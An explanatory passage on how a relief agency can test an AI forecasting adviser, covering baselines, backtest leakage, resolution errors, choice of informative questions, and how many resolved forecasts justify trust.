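**Historical frequency** is the most obvious baseline when records exist, and it gave the 30% for the bridge road. With only ten years of records, a common adjustment is to add one imaginary year with a closure and one without, which gives four in twelve, or 33%. The adjustment matters most when an event has never happened. A road with no closures in ten years gets 8% instead of 0%, so the baseline's logarithmic score can't be infinite the first time the road closes.

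**Persistence** assumes that nothing will change, so an open road stays open and the price of maize stays the same. It suits questions about prices and other quantities that change slowly. The staff still have to turn this assumption into a probability, for instance by checking how often the price has risen by more than 15% in three weeks.

**A local expert**, such as a driver who knows the bridge, sets a harder standard. The expert has to answer on the same day as the adviser, because later information would give the expert an unfair advantage. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) applies the same principle when comparing AI models with prediction markets. It uses each market's last price before a model's training data ended, because the closing price reflects everything traders learned afterwards. Dominus gives a rough sense of how much a short delay matters. On 3,175 ForecastBench questions,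 market prices ten days old had a Brier score of 0.084, and fresh prices scored 0.077.

To find out what the local papers contribute, the staff put the same questions to the same AI without giving it the roads office's log, the hauliers' notes or the traders' prices. If its answers are just as good, the adviser's skill doesn't come from those papers.

ForecastBench runs a similar comparison by giving its own baseline models the same market questions with and without the market price. Dominus reports the results on the Brier Index, a rescaled Brier score on which higher is better and always forecasting 50% scores 50. The models' median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but repeating the price would have scored 70.9. The agency should therefore also compare the adviser's forecasts with the plain figure in the papers, such as the three closures in ten years.

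The staff should compute their chosen baselines before 1 June and say which one will decide the result, because anyone who picks the baseline afterwards can make the adviser look good by choosing the weakest.

### Can AI forecasters beat market prices?

A price on a busy prediction market is probably the hardest baseline to beat, because it combines the judgement of many people with money at stake. Dominus found that none of 527 ForecastBench entrants demonstrably beat the market price, but this result depends on a correction for multiple tests. When someone tests hundreds of forecasters, a few will seem to beat the market by luck. Before the correction, 437 entrants did clearly worse than the price, and two seemed to beat it: Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast. Luck alone would produce about two apparent winners among the 90 entrants that were not clearly worse, if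 none of them had a real advantage. After the correction, no entrant counted as better than the market and 442 counted as worse.

Beating the market is clearly rare, but this result can't rule out that a few forecasters do it by a small margin. The two near misses had uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017, which deserve some weight because other people had singled out both forecasters before Dominus ran the analysis. The benchmark also scores entrants against the market price on the day forecasts are due, which is ten days newer than the price in their prompts. About half the questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which left little room for improvement.

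A forecaster can also be useful without beating the market. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that did worse than the market consensus on a set of busy markets, but combining its forecasts with the consensus gave better results than the consensus alone. Similarly, the agency might keep an adviser that scores slightly worse than the local driver if the two make different mistakes.

Kevin Murphy's *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) seems at first to contradict Dominus. (He is not the Murphy of the decomposition.) His system searches the web step by step, keeps a written summary of the evidence with a running probability, and combines several independent attempts. It significantly outperformed a baseline that used market prices for market questions and historical frequencies for dataset questions.

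The detailed results are closer to what Dominus found. In the September 2026 revision of the paper, the system beat the market price by 2.3 Brier Index points on 200 market questions, a difference that is not statistically significant. The questions came from two dates a fortnight apart. The system did no better than the price on the first date and beat it by 5.1 points on the second. Its success was clearer on the dataset questions, where it beat historical frequencies by 4.5 points. This comparison is more relevant to the relief agency, because most of the agency's own baselines will also be historical frequencies.

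### Why tests on past events can mislead

Kevin Murphy tested his system on questions that had already resolved, a method known as backtesting. The 527 entrants that Dominus analysed were forecasting events that had not yet happened. Backtesting gives an answer at once, so the agency could ask the adviser about last June in the district instead of waiting three weeks. But the test is fair only if the adviser knows nothing that became known after 1 June of that year, which is hard to guarantee.

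One common safeguard is to limit web searches to pages from before the forecast date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) audited this safeguard on about 390 resolved questions. Google's date filter let through at least one page with major information from after the forecast date for 71% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo's did so for 81%. At least one page gave away the answer for 41% of the questions with Google and 55% with DuckDuckGo. For example, a filtered search about a North Korean missile launch as of November 2021 returned a 2016 article with a box of related stories beside it, which mentioned a launch in December 2023.

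Such leaks can greatly improve a score. El Lahib and colleagues gave an AI model different sets of pages for 93 questions. With only clean pages, its average Brier score was 0.242, barely better than always saying 50%. With strongly leaking pages, it was 0.108, an improvement that came from the leaks and not from better forecasting. A typical backtest would be less distorted, because they had picked questions for which some page revealed the answer.

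Paleka and colleagues describe leaks that no date filter can stop. Suppose someone in 2025 tests a forecaster as though it were still 2021, asking whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster that knows the test is taking place in 2025 can work out that the answer must be no, because a yes could not have been confirmed yet. A model may also have learned about events after its official training cutoff, so Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after that date.

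Careful researchers can remove much of the distortion that leakage causes in backtests. *FinForesight* (2026) compared backtests with live forecasts on financial questions, over matching one-week periods and nine combinations of model and task. With ordinary search, the two scores differed by 0.120 on average. Limiting the search to information available at the time cut the gap to 0.062, and adding an AI filter to catch leaks cut it to 0.029. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) instead uses statistics to estimate how much leakage has lowered a model's error on questions that resolved before its training cutoff, and adjusts the score accordingly.

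Kevin Murphy used four safeguards against leakage, including an AI filter and a ban on websites that might show the answer. In an audit of part of the test, a second AI model found later information in only 1.5% of the search results the system saw, so leakage probably doesn't explain most of his results. But the second model also judged that the filter had removed about 30% of the harmless results. A strict backtest can therefore deprive a forecaster of information it would have had in real life.

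Live forecasting avoids these leaks because the answer doesn't exist yet. *Prediction Arena* (2026) has AI models trade on live markets with real money. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov object that profit depends on timing, bet size and willingness to take risks as well as forecasting skill. They note that the models in that experiment lost between 16% and 31% on one exchange but only about 1% on average on another, which would be odd if profit measured forecasting alone. The relief agency can test its adviser live without any trading by sealing the adviser's probabilities before the events.

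A backtest can still save the agency time. If the adviser forecasts last June badly, even with possible leaks in its favour, the staff may decide to skip the live trial. They still need the trial if it does well, because leaks could explain the result.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Even a live trial can go wrong if staff record the wrong outcomes. Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch measured how often AI makes this mistake. Their system wrote 1,499 questions in autumn 2025. In January 2026, three AI agents looked up each answer, and a fourth model was used when they disagreed. An expert checked 100 of the questions by hand and found four mistakes. Two answers were wrong, and two other questions should have been voided instead of answered.

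Based on this sample, the system resolves an estimated 4.9% of questions wrongly, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%, and an estimated 3.9% of the questions it writes should be void. The void rate compares well with Metaculus, where people write the questions and about 8% have ended up void.

The agents had most trouble with databases that require filling in a form and with events that may have happened without being reported. For example, Washington may have added five Venezuelan names to a sanctions list even if no news story mentioned it. Many events in the agency's district could also go unreported. A bridge can close for an afternoon without any mention online, and an AI agent that searches the web would probably record that it stayed open.

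An error like this changes which forecast scores best. Suppose the bridge road has a 30% chance of closing, but the log misses a third of closures. The log will show a closure only 20% of the time. An adviser that correctly forecasts 30% will then score worse on average than one that forecasts 20%, so the staff will underrate the more accurate adviser.

Confident forecasts score worse when staff sometimes record a yes as a no or a no as a yes. If staff have a 5% chance of recording any answer wrongly, they will record an event with a true probability of 2% as happening 6.8% of the time. Paleka and colleagues calculate the effect on the logarithmic score when the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a 5% error rate, an honest forecaster scores slightly worse than one who keeps every forecast between about 9% and 91%. The difference is less than 1% of the score in their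 example, but it would be larger on a list with many near-certain events.

For a small trial, the best remedy is to have a person check every answer. Bosse and colleagues found that careful resolution by hand took 13 minutes per question on average, so ten questions would take a little over two hours. The checker should not have seen the forecasts, because people can read an ambiguous log entry more fairly when they don't know which reading would help the adviser.

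## Which predictions reveal most about the adviser's model of the setting?

A question is informative when an adviser that understands the setting would give a different probability from one that doesn't. In the ten-question trial, the adviser's forecast on the diesel question was 50 percentage points away from the baseline's, so that question could show whether the adviser understood the district. The question about the town's bank could not show this, because the adviser and the baseline gave the bank the same chance of closing.

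### Measuring how much a question can reveal

The staff can estimate a question's value before they ask it. Let p be the probability that a well-informed adviser would give and b the baseline. If the event happens, the likelihood ratio is p/b, which is how many times more probable the informed forecast made that outcome than the baseline did. If the event doesn't happen, the ratio is (1 − p)/(1 − b). Ratios from independent questions multiply, so it is easier to work with their logarithms, which add. If the informed forecast is right, the average log likelihood ratio is

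p ln(p/b) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − b)).

The textbook section *Reference posterior distributions* traces this average to Kullback and Leibler, who used it in 1951 to measure how well one can distinguish two hypotheses using data. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose the staff ask whether more newly arrived families will register in the town than in the hill village. If a well-informed adviser would say 80% and the baseline is 50%, the expected gain is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.193 nats. If they instead ask whether it will rain on at least ten days from 1 to 21 June, anyone who has heard of the rainy season might say 93%, and a well-informed adviser might say 95%. The expected gain is then about 0.0034 nats, so the staff would need about 57 independent questions like this one to learn as much, on average, as they would from the question about the families.

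This calculation assumes that the informed forecast is right, which the staff don't know before the trial. Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956) starts instead from what the experimenter believes beforehand. Suppose the staff are 50% confident that the adviser understands the district, and assume that it would repeat the baseline if it didn't. If more families register in the town, their confidence rises to 62%, and if not, it falls to 29%. The rain question would move their confidence only to 51% or 42%, and the drop to 42% would be rare.

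Lindley's measure is the reduction in uncertainty, averaged over the possible results. The staff start with 0.693 nats of uncertainty. The question about the families removes about 0.051 nats on average, or 7%, and the rain question removes about 0.1%. The first reduction is still about 57 times the second, but even the better question leaves most of the uncertainty.

The gap in percentage points between the two forecasts can be a misleading guide to how much a question reveals. If the baseline for a bridge collapse is 1% and a well-informed adviser would say 10%, the expected gain is about 0.144 nats. The same nine-point gap between 50% and 59% gives only 0.016 nats. But the collapse question's expected gain comes entirely from the one case in ten when the bridge collapses, and in the other nine the result counts slightly against the informed adviser. *On the Measure of the Information in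 a Statistical Experiment* (Ginebra, 2007) shows that any measure of information meeting some minimal requirements amounts to a measure of how much the likelihood ratio varies. On a list of ten questions, some of that variation should come from events that are reasonably likely to happen.

The staff also need a value for p before the adviser answers. If they waited and then picked the questions it answered most confidently, its confidence would determine what the trial covers. They could instead show a long list of draft questions to someone who knows the district and someone who doesn't, and keep the ones on which the two disagree most.

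### Questions that the advice depends on

Lindley applied his measure to experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach decisions. The relief agency has to decide where to put its depots, so it needs questions that are relevant to that decision as well as informative.

Suppose the adviser predicts which days will be wet and how high the river will rise, and easily beats the historical averages. It also assumes that traders in the town will restock when the price of maize goes up, because traders in the old region did. But most traders in the new district buy on credit from one merchant in the lowlands, who stops lending as soon as the road floods. The adviser's forecasts of rain and river levels would be just as good whether or not it knew about the merchant, so the agency cannot learn from them that the town may run out of grain.

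To find questions that could give a warning, the staff take one assumption at a time. For each draft question, they ask people who know the district how probable the event would be if the assumption were true and how probable if it were false. Those two numbers replace p and b in the formula. For the assumption that traders will go on selling grain, the answers might look like this (the figures are invented):

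| Question | If traders go on selling | If traders stop | Expected gain in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it rain on at least ten days from 1 to 21 June? | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Will maize cost over 15% more on 21 June than on 1 June? | 15% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Will at least 20 grain stalls open on 18 June? | 80% | 35% | 0.43 |
| Will at least three of four named traders agree on 14 June to sell 50 sacks at that day's price? | 85% | 30% | 0.65 |

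The agency originally asked about the maize price, which is a weak test of what the traders are doing. The price can jump because of a fuel shortage while the traders carry on as usual, or stay flat because there is nothing left to sell. Asking the traders to sell some grain is a more direct test and, on these figures, reveals over four times as much.

Some assumptions aren't worth testing. If the agency would lease the town depot whether or not the traders kept selling, it can ask about something else. When an assumption does matter, asking several questions about it is safer than asking one, because any single question can go wrong for reasons specific to it. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a similar proposal by Peter Scoblic and Phil Tetlock to use clusters of questions for early signs of which of several imagined futures is emerging.

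### Risky predictions and severe tests

The psychologist Paul Meehl, drawing on Karl Popper, argued that a successful prediction supports a theory only if it is risky, meaning that it would probably fail if the theory were wrong. He imagined having a theory of the weather. If it predicts rain at some point next April and rain falls, nobody should be impressed. If it correctly predicts that it will rain on seven of the 30 days, without saying which, that could be a coincidence. But if it correctly names the seven days, people should start to take it seriously. There are about two million ways to choose seven days out of 30, so a lucky guess is very unlikely.

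The philosopher Mayo (2025) similarly argues in *Severe Testing* that data support a claim only if they agree with it and the claim would probably not have passed the test so well had it been false. The rainfall questions do not meet the second condition as a test of the adviser's assumption about the traders, because the adviser would have scored just as well on them had the assumption been false. The request for 50 sacks is a better test because, by the table's figures, the traders would agree to it only 30% of the time if they were about to stop selling.

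Mayo also warns about comparing a claim with only one rival. One white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, so it gives overwhelming relative support to the claim that 90% of swans are white. But it hardly tests the figure of 90%, since seeing a white swan would be no surprise even if only 30% were white.

A forecast trial with one baseline has the same weakness. If the adviser gives 80% to more families choosing the town and the baseline gives 50%, a correct forecast favours the adviser over someone with no idea. But suppose the same AI, without the local papers, would have said 78% because displaced people usually head for towns. The adviser's expected gain over that rival is only about 0.001 nats, so the staff would learn almost nothing about whether it understands this particular district. They should check each question against more than one rival, especially an adviser that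 understands districts in general but not this one.

Statisticians disagree about how much severity matters once the results are in. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers hold that the evidence depends only on how probable the observed data are under the competing hypotheses. Mayo objects in reply that this ignores how someone chose the hypotheses or the data, so a claim tailored to fit the results can look strongly supported. The dispute matters less when the staff are choosing questions, because the expected gain already averages over the possible results. It matters more afterwards if someone has dropped the questions that went badly, because the likelihood ratio for the rest doesn't reflect the omission.

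Failed predictions are hard to interpret as well. Meehl pointed out that a theory yields a prediction only with the help of other assumptions, so a failure shows only that the theory or at least one of those assumptions is wrong. Suppose just two of the five hauliers offer a truck. The adviser may have misjudged them, or the phone network may have been down when the agency called. The adviser's defenders could always blame the network. The staff can prevent this by deciding beforehand what must be true for the test to count, such as that all five hauliers answered the phone, and voiding the question if it isn't.

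### Levels, changes, rankings and probes

The form of a question also affects how much it reveals. Questions about levels are often the weakest. Anyone who knows that maize costs 50 shillings a kilo today can predict that it will cost over 40 in three weeks. Knowing today's price doesn't help an adviser predict whether the price will rise by more than 15%. But changes over three weeks can be so erratic that even the best-informed adviser's predictions stay close to the baseline, and then questions about changes reveal no more than questions about levels.

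Rankings are useful for choosing between sites. The staff could ask the adviser to rank five villages by how many new families will arrive. There are 120 possible orders, so a correct ranking is hard to get by luck. However, a ranking doesn't show how large the differences are. The top village may lead by three families or by 3,000, and the agency would need a much larger depot there in the second case.

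Asking for a numerical range tests whether the adviser can predict the size of an outcome. Suppose the adviser gives an 80% chance that between 400 and 600 families will register in the town, and the baseline gives that range only 25%. The expected gain is 0.67 nats, more than three times that of the question about which place will attract more families. Narrower ranges are riskier predictions, and an adviser could avoid the risk by choosing a range so wide that it predicts almost nothing. The staff should therefore set the ranges themselves and ask for the probability of each.

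The staff can check some predictions the same day, because the answer is already in a record the adviser hasn't seen. For example, the clinic may have a paper register of last June's patients. If it was never put online, the answers shouldn't have leaked into the adviser's training data or search results, a problem that spoils most tests on past events. The staff should write the questions before they open the register. Otherwise, someone who has just read about an outbreak there might ask whether diarrhoea cases exceeded 50 in a week, which would hint at the answer.

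Withholding the register leaves the adviser less informed, so the staff should hand it over after scoring the answers and let the adviser revise its recommendation. They also need to ask some questions about this June, in case conditions have changed.

The agency can also create its own events with small probes, such as asking traders for 50 sacks, telephoning hauliers, or holding a one-day distribution and counting who comes. The agency gets answers within days and can test behaviour that might not otherwise appear before July. But traders who will sell 50 sacks may refuse to sell 5,000, and the effects of a whole depot are harder to forecast than the response to a phone call.

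### Early signs of later events

The staff need to ask about early events that bear on what happens in August. A question about August itself would be highly relevant, but the agency will have signed its leases before anyone learns the answer. A question about next Tuesday would be answered in time but may have little to do with August.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find such events for a much more distant question, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. For the Forecasting Research Institute, they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees named plausible events in the coming decades that would change their estimate, and said by how much. A conditional tree is a diagram of these answers. Each event branches into "happens" and "doesn't happen", and each branch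 leads to a new estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100.

The interviews led to 75 forecast questions. Eight superforecasters judged how likely each event was and how far it would move their forecast for 2100, first in about a minute per question and then, for a shortlist, in about 20 minutes. McCaslin and colleagues used these judgements to score each question by the share of uncertainty about 2100 that its answer would be expected to remove. A question about an event that would greatly change the forecast but will almost certainly never happen scores low. The 7% figure for the agency's question about families is a similar measure, but of uncertainty about whether the adviser understands the district.

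The superforecasters also rated some of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). One of the best was whether, by 2030, AI systems would stop large numbers of people from voting, moving freely or using their money. It scored 3.55%, while popular questions about AI-made films and chess scored 0.00%.

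This is encouraging but limited evidence for the method. The popular questions were not meant to be early signs of extinction, so they were easy to beat. Only seven or eight people rated the questions, and their views differed so much that one enthusiastic rater could push a question to the top. The scores also measure how far people expect to change their minds, and nobody can check whether they do until the questions resolve. Even in 2030, nobody will be able to check whether the events were good signs of what happens by 2100.

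In the study, a separate group of 11 experts expected to learn less from questions that would resolve sooner. They rated questions resolving by 2030 at 0.63% on average and those resolving between 2050 and 2070 at 5.9%, about nine times higher (p = 0.043). They thought the early and late events were about equally likely, but expected the late ones to change their forecasts more.

The relief agency's horizon is weeks instead of decades, but the trade-off is similar. Suppose the staff think there is a 60% chance that most families displaced in August will go to the town, and a two-in-three chance that most of June's arrivals will. If most of June's arrivals do, the staff would raise their August estimate to 70%, and otherwise they would lower it to 40%. Learning the June result would remove, on average, about 6% of their uncertainty about August, because both groups choose for some of the same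 reasons, such as where they have relatives and which road is open. A question about the bank's opening hours in June would be answered just as soon but would probably remove none of that uncertainty.

Leasing the town depot only for July would help here too, because the answers to questions that resolve in late July could still affect where the stock goes in August.

### Questioning AI systems about places they have explored

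AI researchers face the same problem in simulated worlds, where they can check the answers exactly. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a procedure called WorldTest. An AI system first explores an unfamiliar environment with no goal or reward, and can restart it any number of times. The testers then change the environment or set a task in it, and score how well the system performs. They tell it beforehand what type of task to expect, but not the details. They never inspect its internal workings, so they can test people in the same way.

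AutumnBench has 43 small grid worlds, including simple games and simulations of growing plants. Each world has three tasks. In the first, the system watches a sequence with parts hidden and picks the correct final picture from six options. In the second, one of the world's rules changes partway through, and the system has to identify when. In the third, it has to reach a target arrangement by taking a series of actions. A system that had only memorised a successful routine might manage one of these tasks, but it would probably struggle to complete all three.

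Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. People did better in every world and on every type of task. The comparison favoured them, because the "human" score for each problem was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had one attempt. All five models date from 2025, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

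The models' mistakes are more useful to the agency than their scores. People often restarted a world and repeated much the same actions, apparently to test an idea about how it worked. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet never restarted 31 of the 43 worlds. Models also tended to keep using a rule they had learned while exploring, even after noticing evidence against it. The staff could check for this fault by asking some questions twice. For example, if the bridge road closes on 5 June, they can ask again about the hauliers and the grain stalls, record the new forecasts separately, and see whether the adviser has worked out what the closure means for both.

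The design of WorldTest suggests another precaution. While the adviser is gathering information, the staff can tell it that they will ask about roads, trade and where families go, without saying which roads or dates. The adviser then has reason to learn how the district works in general instead of looking up a few answers.

The more recent *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that makes predictions to test its own beliefs. The system records what it learns as rules, each stating that a certain action will have a certain result under a certain condition. It forms a rule when something unexpected happens or when it lacks a fact it needs for a decision. It runs an experiment only if the result could change what it does next, and it fixes in advance what would count for or against the rule. If the rule's condition never occurs, it treats the test as inconclusive.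 It never confirms a rule solely from the event that first suggested it.

In one simulated laboratory, the system had to find a hidden formula linking a property of crystals to the setting of a reactor. It tested several rival formulas, then committed to a prediction for a crystal it had not yet tried. It completed 10 of the 12 standard tasks and 7 of the 12 harder ones, while three other systems completed none. In another simulated world, the key that opened a door changed without warning. The system solved about 70% of episodes in fresh runs, compared with 1% for a version that used the same AI model but could not act on learned rules.

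A third test supports asking an adviser questions instead of relying on its past successes. The systems had to grow plants, and success depended on a hidden rule about nutrients. Two of the comparison systems completed 75% of the harder tasks but scored zero on a separate test of whether they had worked out the rule. The agency's two good years in the old region could likewise have come from an adviser that didn't know why the depots worked.

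All these results come from text-based simulations, where experiments are easy to run. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real settings would need statistical tests, because the same action can have different results, and that some experiments would be costly or impossible to undo. Their system also marks its own predictions, which a forecast trial should never allow. But the staff could easily borrow the three-part rule. They could ask the adviser to restate its recommendation in that form, for example "if the bridge road closes and we offer double pay, at least three hauliers will use the hill track", and turn each rule into a question.

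### Who should write the questions?

The adviser can draft questions in seconds, though it might choose ones that are easy to get right. Even an incomplete list of its assumptions gives other people something to correct. The forum post *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* notes that correcting a flawed model is much easier than producing one from scratch. For example, a trader who has never thought in terms of assumptions may see at once that the adviser misunderstands credit.

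Local people probably know best where an outsider would go wrong, but they may have never written questions that have clear answers. McCaslin and colleagues had experts supply the events and a separate team turn them into precise questions. That team tried several wordings and looked for cases in which a question would resolve as true although the event the expert cared about had not happened, or as false although it had. The agency could do the same by asking a driver, a nurse and a trader what newcomers usually get wrong about the district, then having its own staff work out which record would settle each point.

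Guessing the answers instead of having those conversations would be risky for the staff. At one stage, McCaslin et al. asked colleagues who knew the experts' views well to pick questions on their behalf. Their choices only weakly matched the experts' own ratings. These colleagues and the superforecasters both ranked a question about AI systems making purchases on their own in the bottom half, but it came second in the experts' ratings for 2030.

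The full method would take too long for a relief agency that needs to lease depots. It involved more than 20 interviews, and the experts were much less willing to rate questions than to suggest them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview and suggest that AI could do some of the work. At that rate, five or six short conversations might be enough for a list of ten questions.

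At least one of the people writing the questions should think the recommendation is wrong. A colleague who would rather put most of the stock in the hill village has good reason to look for the assumption most likely to fail. That colleague may also write unfair questions, so another member of staff should check the wording. Neither of them should see the adviser's forecasts until the list is final.

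## How many resolved forecasts justify trust?

The number of resolved forecasts needed depends on how far the adviser's probabilities are from the baseline's, how closely the questions are related, how confident the agency was beforehand, and how serious a mistake would be. About 40 unrelated questions can be enough to tell which is better when the adviser and the baseline disagree sharply, but it can take thousands when their probabilities differ by only a few percentage points.

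With only ten questions, luck can strongly affect whether the adviser outscores a baseline. Suppose the adviser gives an 80% chance to each of ten independent events whose true chance is 50%, and the baseline correctly gives 50%. The adviser will still get the better average Brier score if seven or more of the events happen, which has a 17% chance. If the true chance of each event is 80%, the adviser will get the worse score 12% of the time.

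### Fixing the number in advance

The simplest plan is to choose the number of questions before the trial and look at the result once. Let q be the adviser's probability, b the baseline, d the difference q − b and X the outcome, coded 1 or 0 as before. The adviser's Brier advantage on one question is

(b − X)² − (q − X)² = b² − q² + 2dX.

If the adviser is right, X has mean q and variance q(1 − q). The advantage therefore has mean b² − q² + 2dq = d² and variance 4d²q(1 − q). Over n independent questions, the average advantage still has mean d², but its standard deviation shrinks to 2|d|√(q(1 − q)/n).

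The staff then choose how often they are willing to be wrong. A common choice is a 5% chance of approving an adviser that has no real advantage and an 80% chance of recognising one that does. On a normal curve, this requires the true advantage to be 1.645 + 0.842, or about 2.49, standard deviations above zero. Solving for n gives

n ≈ 6.2 × 4q(1 − q)/d².

If the adviser forecasts 80% and the baseline is 50%, the staff need about 44 questions. If the adviser forecasts 60%, they need about 590. Doubling the gap between the two forecasts doubles the noise in the result but quadruples the expected advantage, so the staff need roughly a quarter as many questions.

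The formula assumes that the adviser's probabilities are exactly right, and the number of questions needed can change greatly if they aren't. Suppose the events the adviser puts at 80% happen 70% of the time. Its forecasts are still more accurate than a baseline of 50%, but their expected advantage falls from 0.09 to 0.03, and the staff would need about 520 questions to detect it instead of 44.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong

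The agency would rather not wait for the 44th answer if the first 20 are convincing. But with a standard test, stopping early on a good result makes false approvals more common. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated 600 pairs of forecasts in which neither forecaster was better. A standard test should wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. When they also checked the result after 150, 300 and 450 forecasts, and stopped if it was significant, the error rate rose to 12%.

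Likelihood ratios avoid this problem. If the adviser puts each event at 80% and the baseline puts it at 50%, the staff multiply the running ratio by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, when an event happens and by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, when it doesn't. Each failure cancels about two successes. If the adviser's 80% is accurate, the natural logarithm of the ratio grows by 0.193 nats per question on average. Since the logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, the ratio takes about 16 questions on average to reach 20 to 1. Seven successes in a row are enough to pass that level, but an unlucky adviser may need more than 30 questions.

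The staff can check this ratio after every answer because of a theorem Jean Ville published in 1939. If the baseline is right, the next multiplier averages 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1, so the ratio has no tendency to rise. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one shilling and places only fair bets. If she had more than one chance in 20 of ever reaching 20 shillings, she could plan to stop there and expect to finish with more than one shilling on average, which is impossible with fair bets. Ville's inequality therefore limits the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 to at most 5% if the baseline is right, however often the staff check.

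Most of the drop from 44 questions to 16 comes from testing an easier claim, not from stopping early. The ratio compares two possibilities, that the adviser is exactly right and that the baseline is. A fixed list of 16 questions with a pass mark of 12 would distinguish them about as well. Coin tosses would pass 4% of the time and a correct adviser 80%.

The easier claim can also mislead. Suppose the true chance is 64%. The baseline's 50% is slightly closer to the truth than the adviser's 80%, so the baseline has the better expected Brier score. But Ville's guarantee no longer applies, because the baseline isn't exactly right, and the ratio has about a two-in-three chance of eventually reaching 20 to 1 in the adviser's favor.

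Henzi and Ziegel show how to fix this. To test whether the adviser has the better expected Brier score, the staff replace the baseline in the ratio with the midpoint of the two forecasts, here 65%, so the multipliers become 0.8/0.65 and 0.2/0.35. The 5% limit now holds whenever the baseline is at least as close to the truth as the adviser, but reaching 20 to 1 takes about 55 questions on average. The table compares the three methods when the adviser is right and the baseline is 50%. The figures are approximate, especially the small ones.

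| Adviser's forecast | Fixed list | 20 to 1, if the alternative is that the baseline is exactly right | 20 to 1, if the alternative is that the baseline is at least as close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 590 | 150 | 590 |
| 70% | 130 | 36 | 140 |
| 80% | 44 | 16 | 55 |
| 90% | 14 | 8 | 26 |

Henzi and Ziegel acknowledge that tests that allow early stopping are generally less able to detect a real difference than tests with a fixed sample size. Early stopping can still save a lot of time when one forecaster is clearly better. In their study of rain forecasts for four European airports, one comparison reached 10 to 1 after only 9% of the data.

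A further limitation of their test is that a high ratio shows only that the adviser was better on some questions, because the test starts by assuming that the baseline is at least as good on every question. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, give the example of a forecaster who is slightly better than a rival every Sunday and much worse on the other six days. A powerful test of that assumption would reject it and so favour this forecaster.

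Choe and Ramdas instead estimate the average difference in score, with a margin of error that stays valid however often someone checks it. They used the method to compare forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games. The betting odds were better on average, but the method needed about 10,000 games to establish this because the two sets of forecasts were usually close together. Because the method makes no assumptions about how the outcomes arise, its margin of error is wide in a small trial. After 40 questions, the simplest version of their formula gives a margin of about 0.5 on either side of the average difference, much larger than the expected advantage of 0.09 for the adviser with 80% forecasts.

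For the relief agency, the likelihood ratio is more practical, but the staff have to be careful about when they count each answer. The question about the bridge road can resolve as true on 3 June but can't resolve as false until 21 June. If the staff stop on 10 June and count only what has resolved, every question of this kind that they count will have come out true, and any adviser that gave high probabilities will look good. So the staff should count each question on its final date, even if they learn the answer earlier.

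The staff should also be wary of stopping while related questions are still open. Henzi and Ziegel propose stopping only if the evidence would remain strong enough however those questions are resolved. If two events that the adviser put at 80% and the baseline at 50% are still undecided, the worst outcome is that neither happens, which would multiply the ratio by 0.4 twice. The staff would therefore need a ratio of 125 to 1 before stopping to be sure that it stays at least 20 to 1.

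The staff also need a threshold for rejecting the adviser. A ratio of 1 to 20 is reasonable, because Ville's inequality limits the chance that the ratio ever falls that low if the adviser is right. If the ratio has reached neither threshold by the time the leases are due, the result is inconclusive.

### From evidence to confidence

To work out how confident to be in the adviser, the agency's staff have to multiply the likelihood ratio by the odds they gave beforehand that it understood the district. If they thought there was a 20% chance, their odds were 1 to 4. A likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 raises these to 5 to 1, which is a confidence of about 83%. The same ratio would justify 95% confidence only if they had started at about even odds.

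The confidence the agency needs depends on how the loss from relying on a bad adviser compares with the gain from relying on a good one. If the two are equal, any confidence above 50% is enough. If the loss is four times the gain, the agency needs 80%, and if it is 19 times the gain, the agency needs 95%. The next table gives the average number of questions needed to reach each level, again with an adviser that correctly gives a probability of 80% and a baseline of 50%. It assumes that an adviser without understanding would do no better than the baseline's probabilities imply.

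| Confidence beforehand | To reach 50% | To reach 80% | To reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7 | 14 | 22 |
| 50% | 0 | 7 | 15 |
| 70% | 0 | 3 | 11 |

By this calculation, an agency that is already 70% confident and can easily cancel its lease needs no trial. A sceptical agency about to sign an expensive lease needs 22 questions, which is still manageable. But most real questions provide less evidence, because the adviser and the baseline don't always differ by 30 points.

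The agency's ten-question trial is more typical. Multiplying the ratios for all ten outcomes gives about 3 to 1 in the adviser's favour, which would raise a confidence of 70% to 87%. As with the Brier score, the result depends on the diesel question: if the diesel had lasted, the ratio would have been about 3 to 1 against the adviser. The staff could have added up the expected gain from each question beforehand and seen that ten questions would settle little, since even a correct adviser could expect to reach only about 4 to 1.

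### Related questions

All these calculations assume that the questions are independent, but a wet June in the district could close the bridge road, raise the price of maize and keep the hauliers at home. If the adviser predicts a dry June and June is dry, it may be right about all three for the same reason, in which case the three forecasts give the staff only as much evidence about the adviser as one would.

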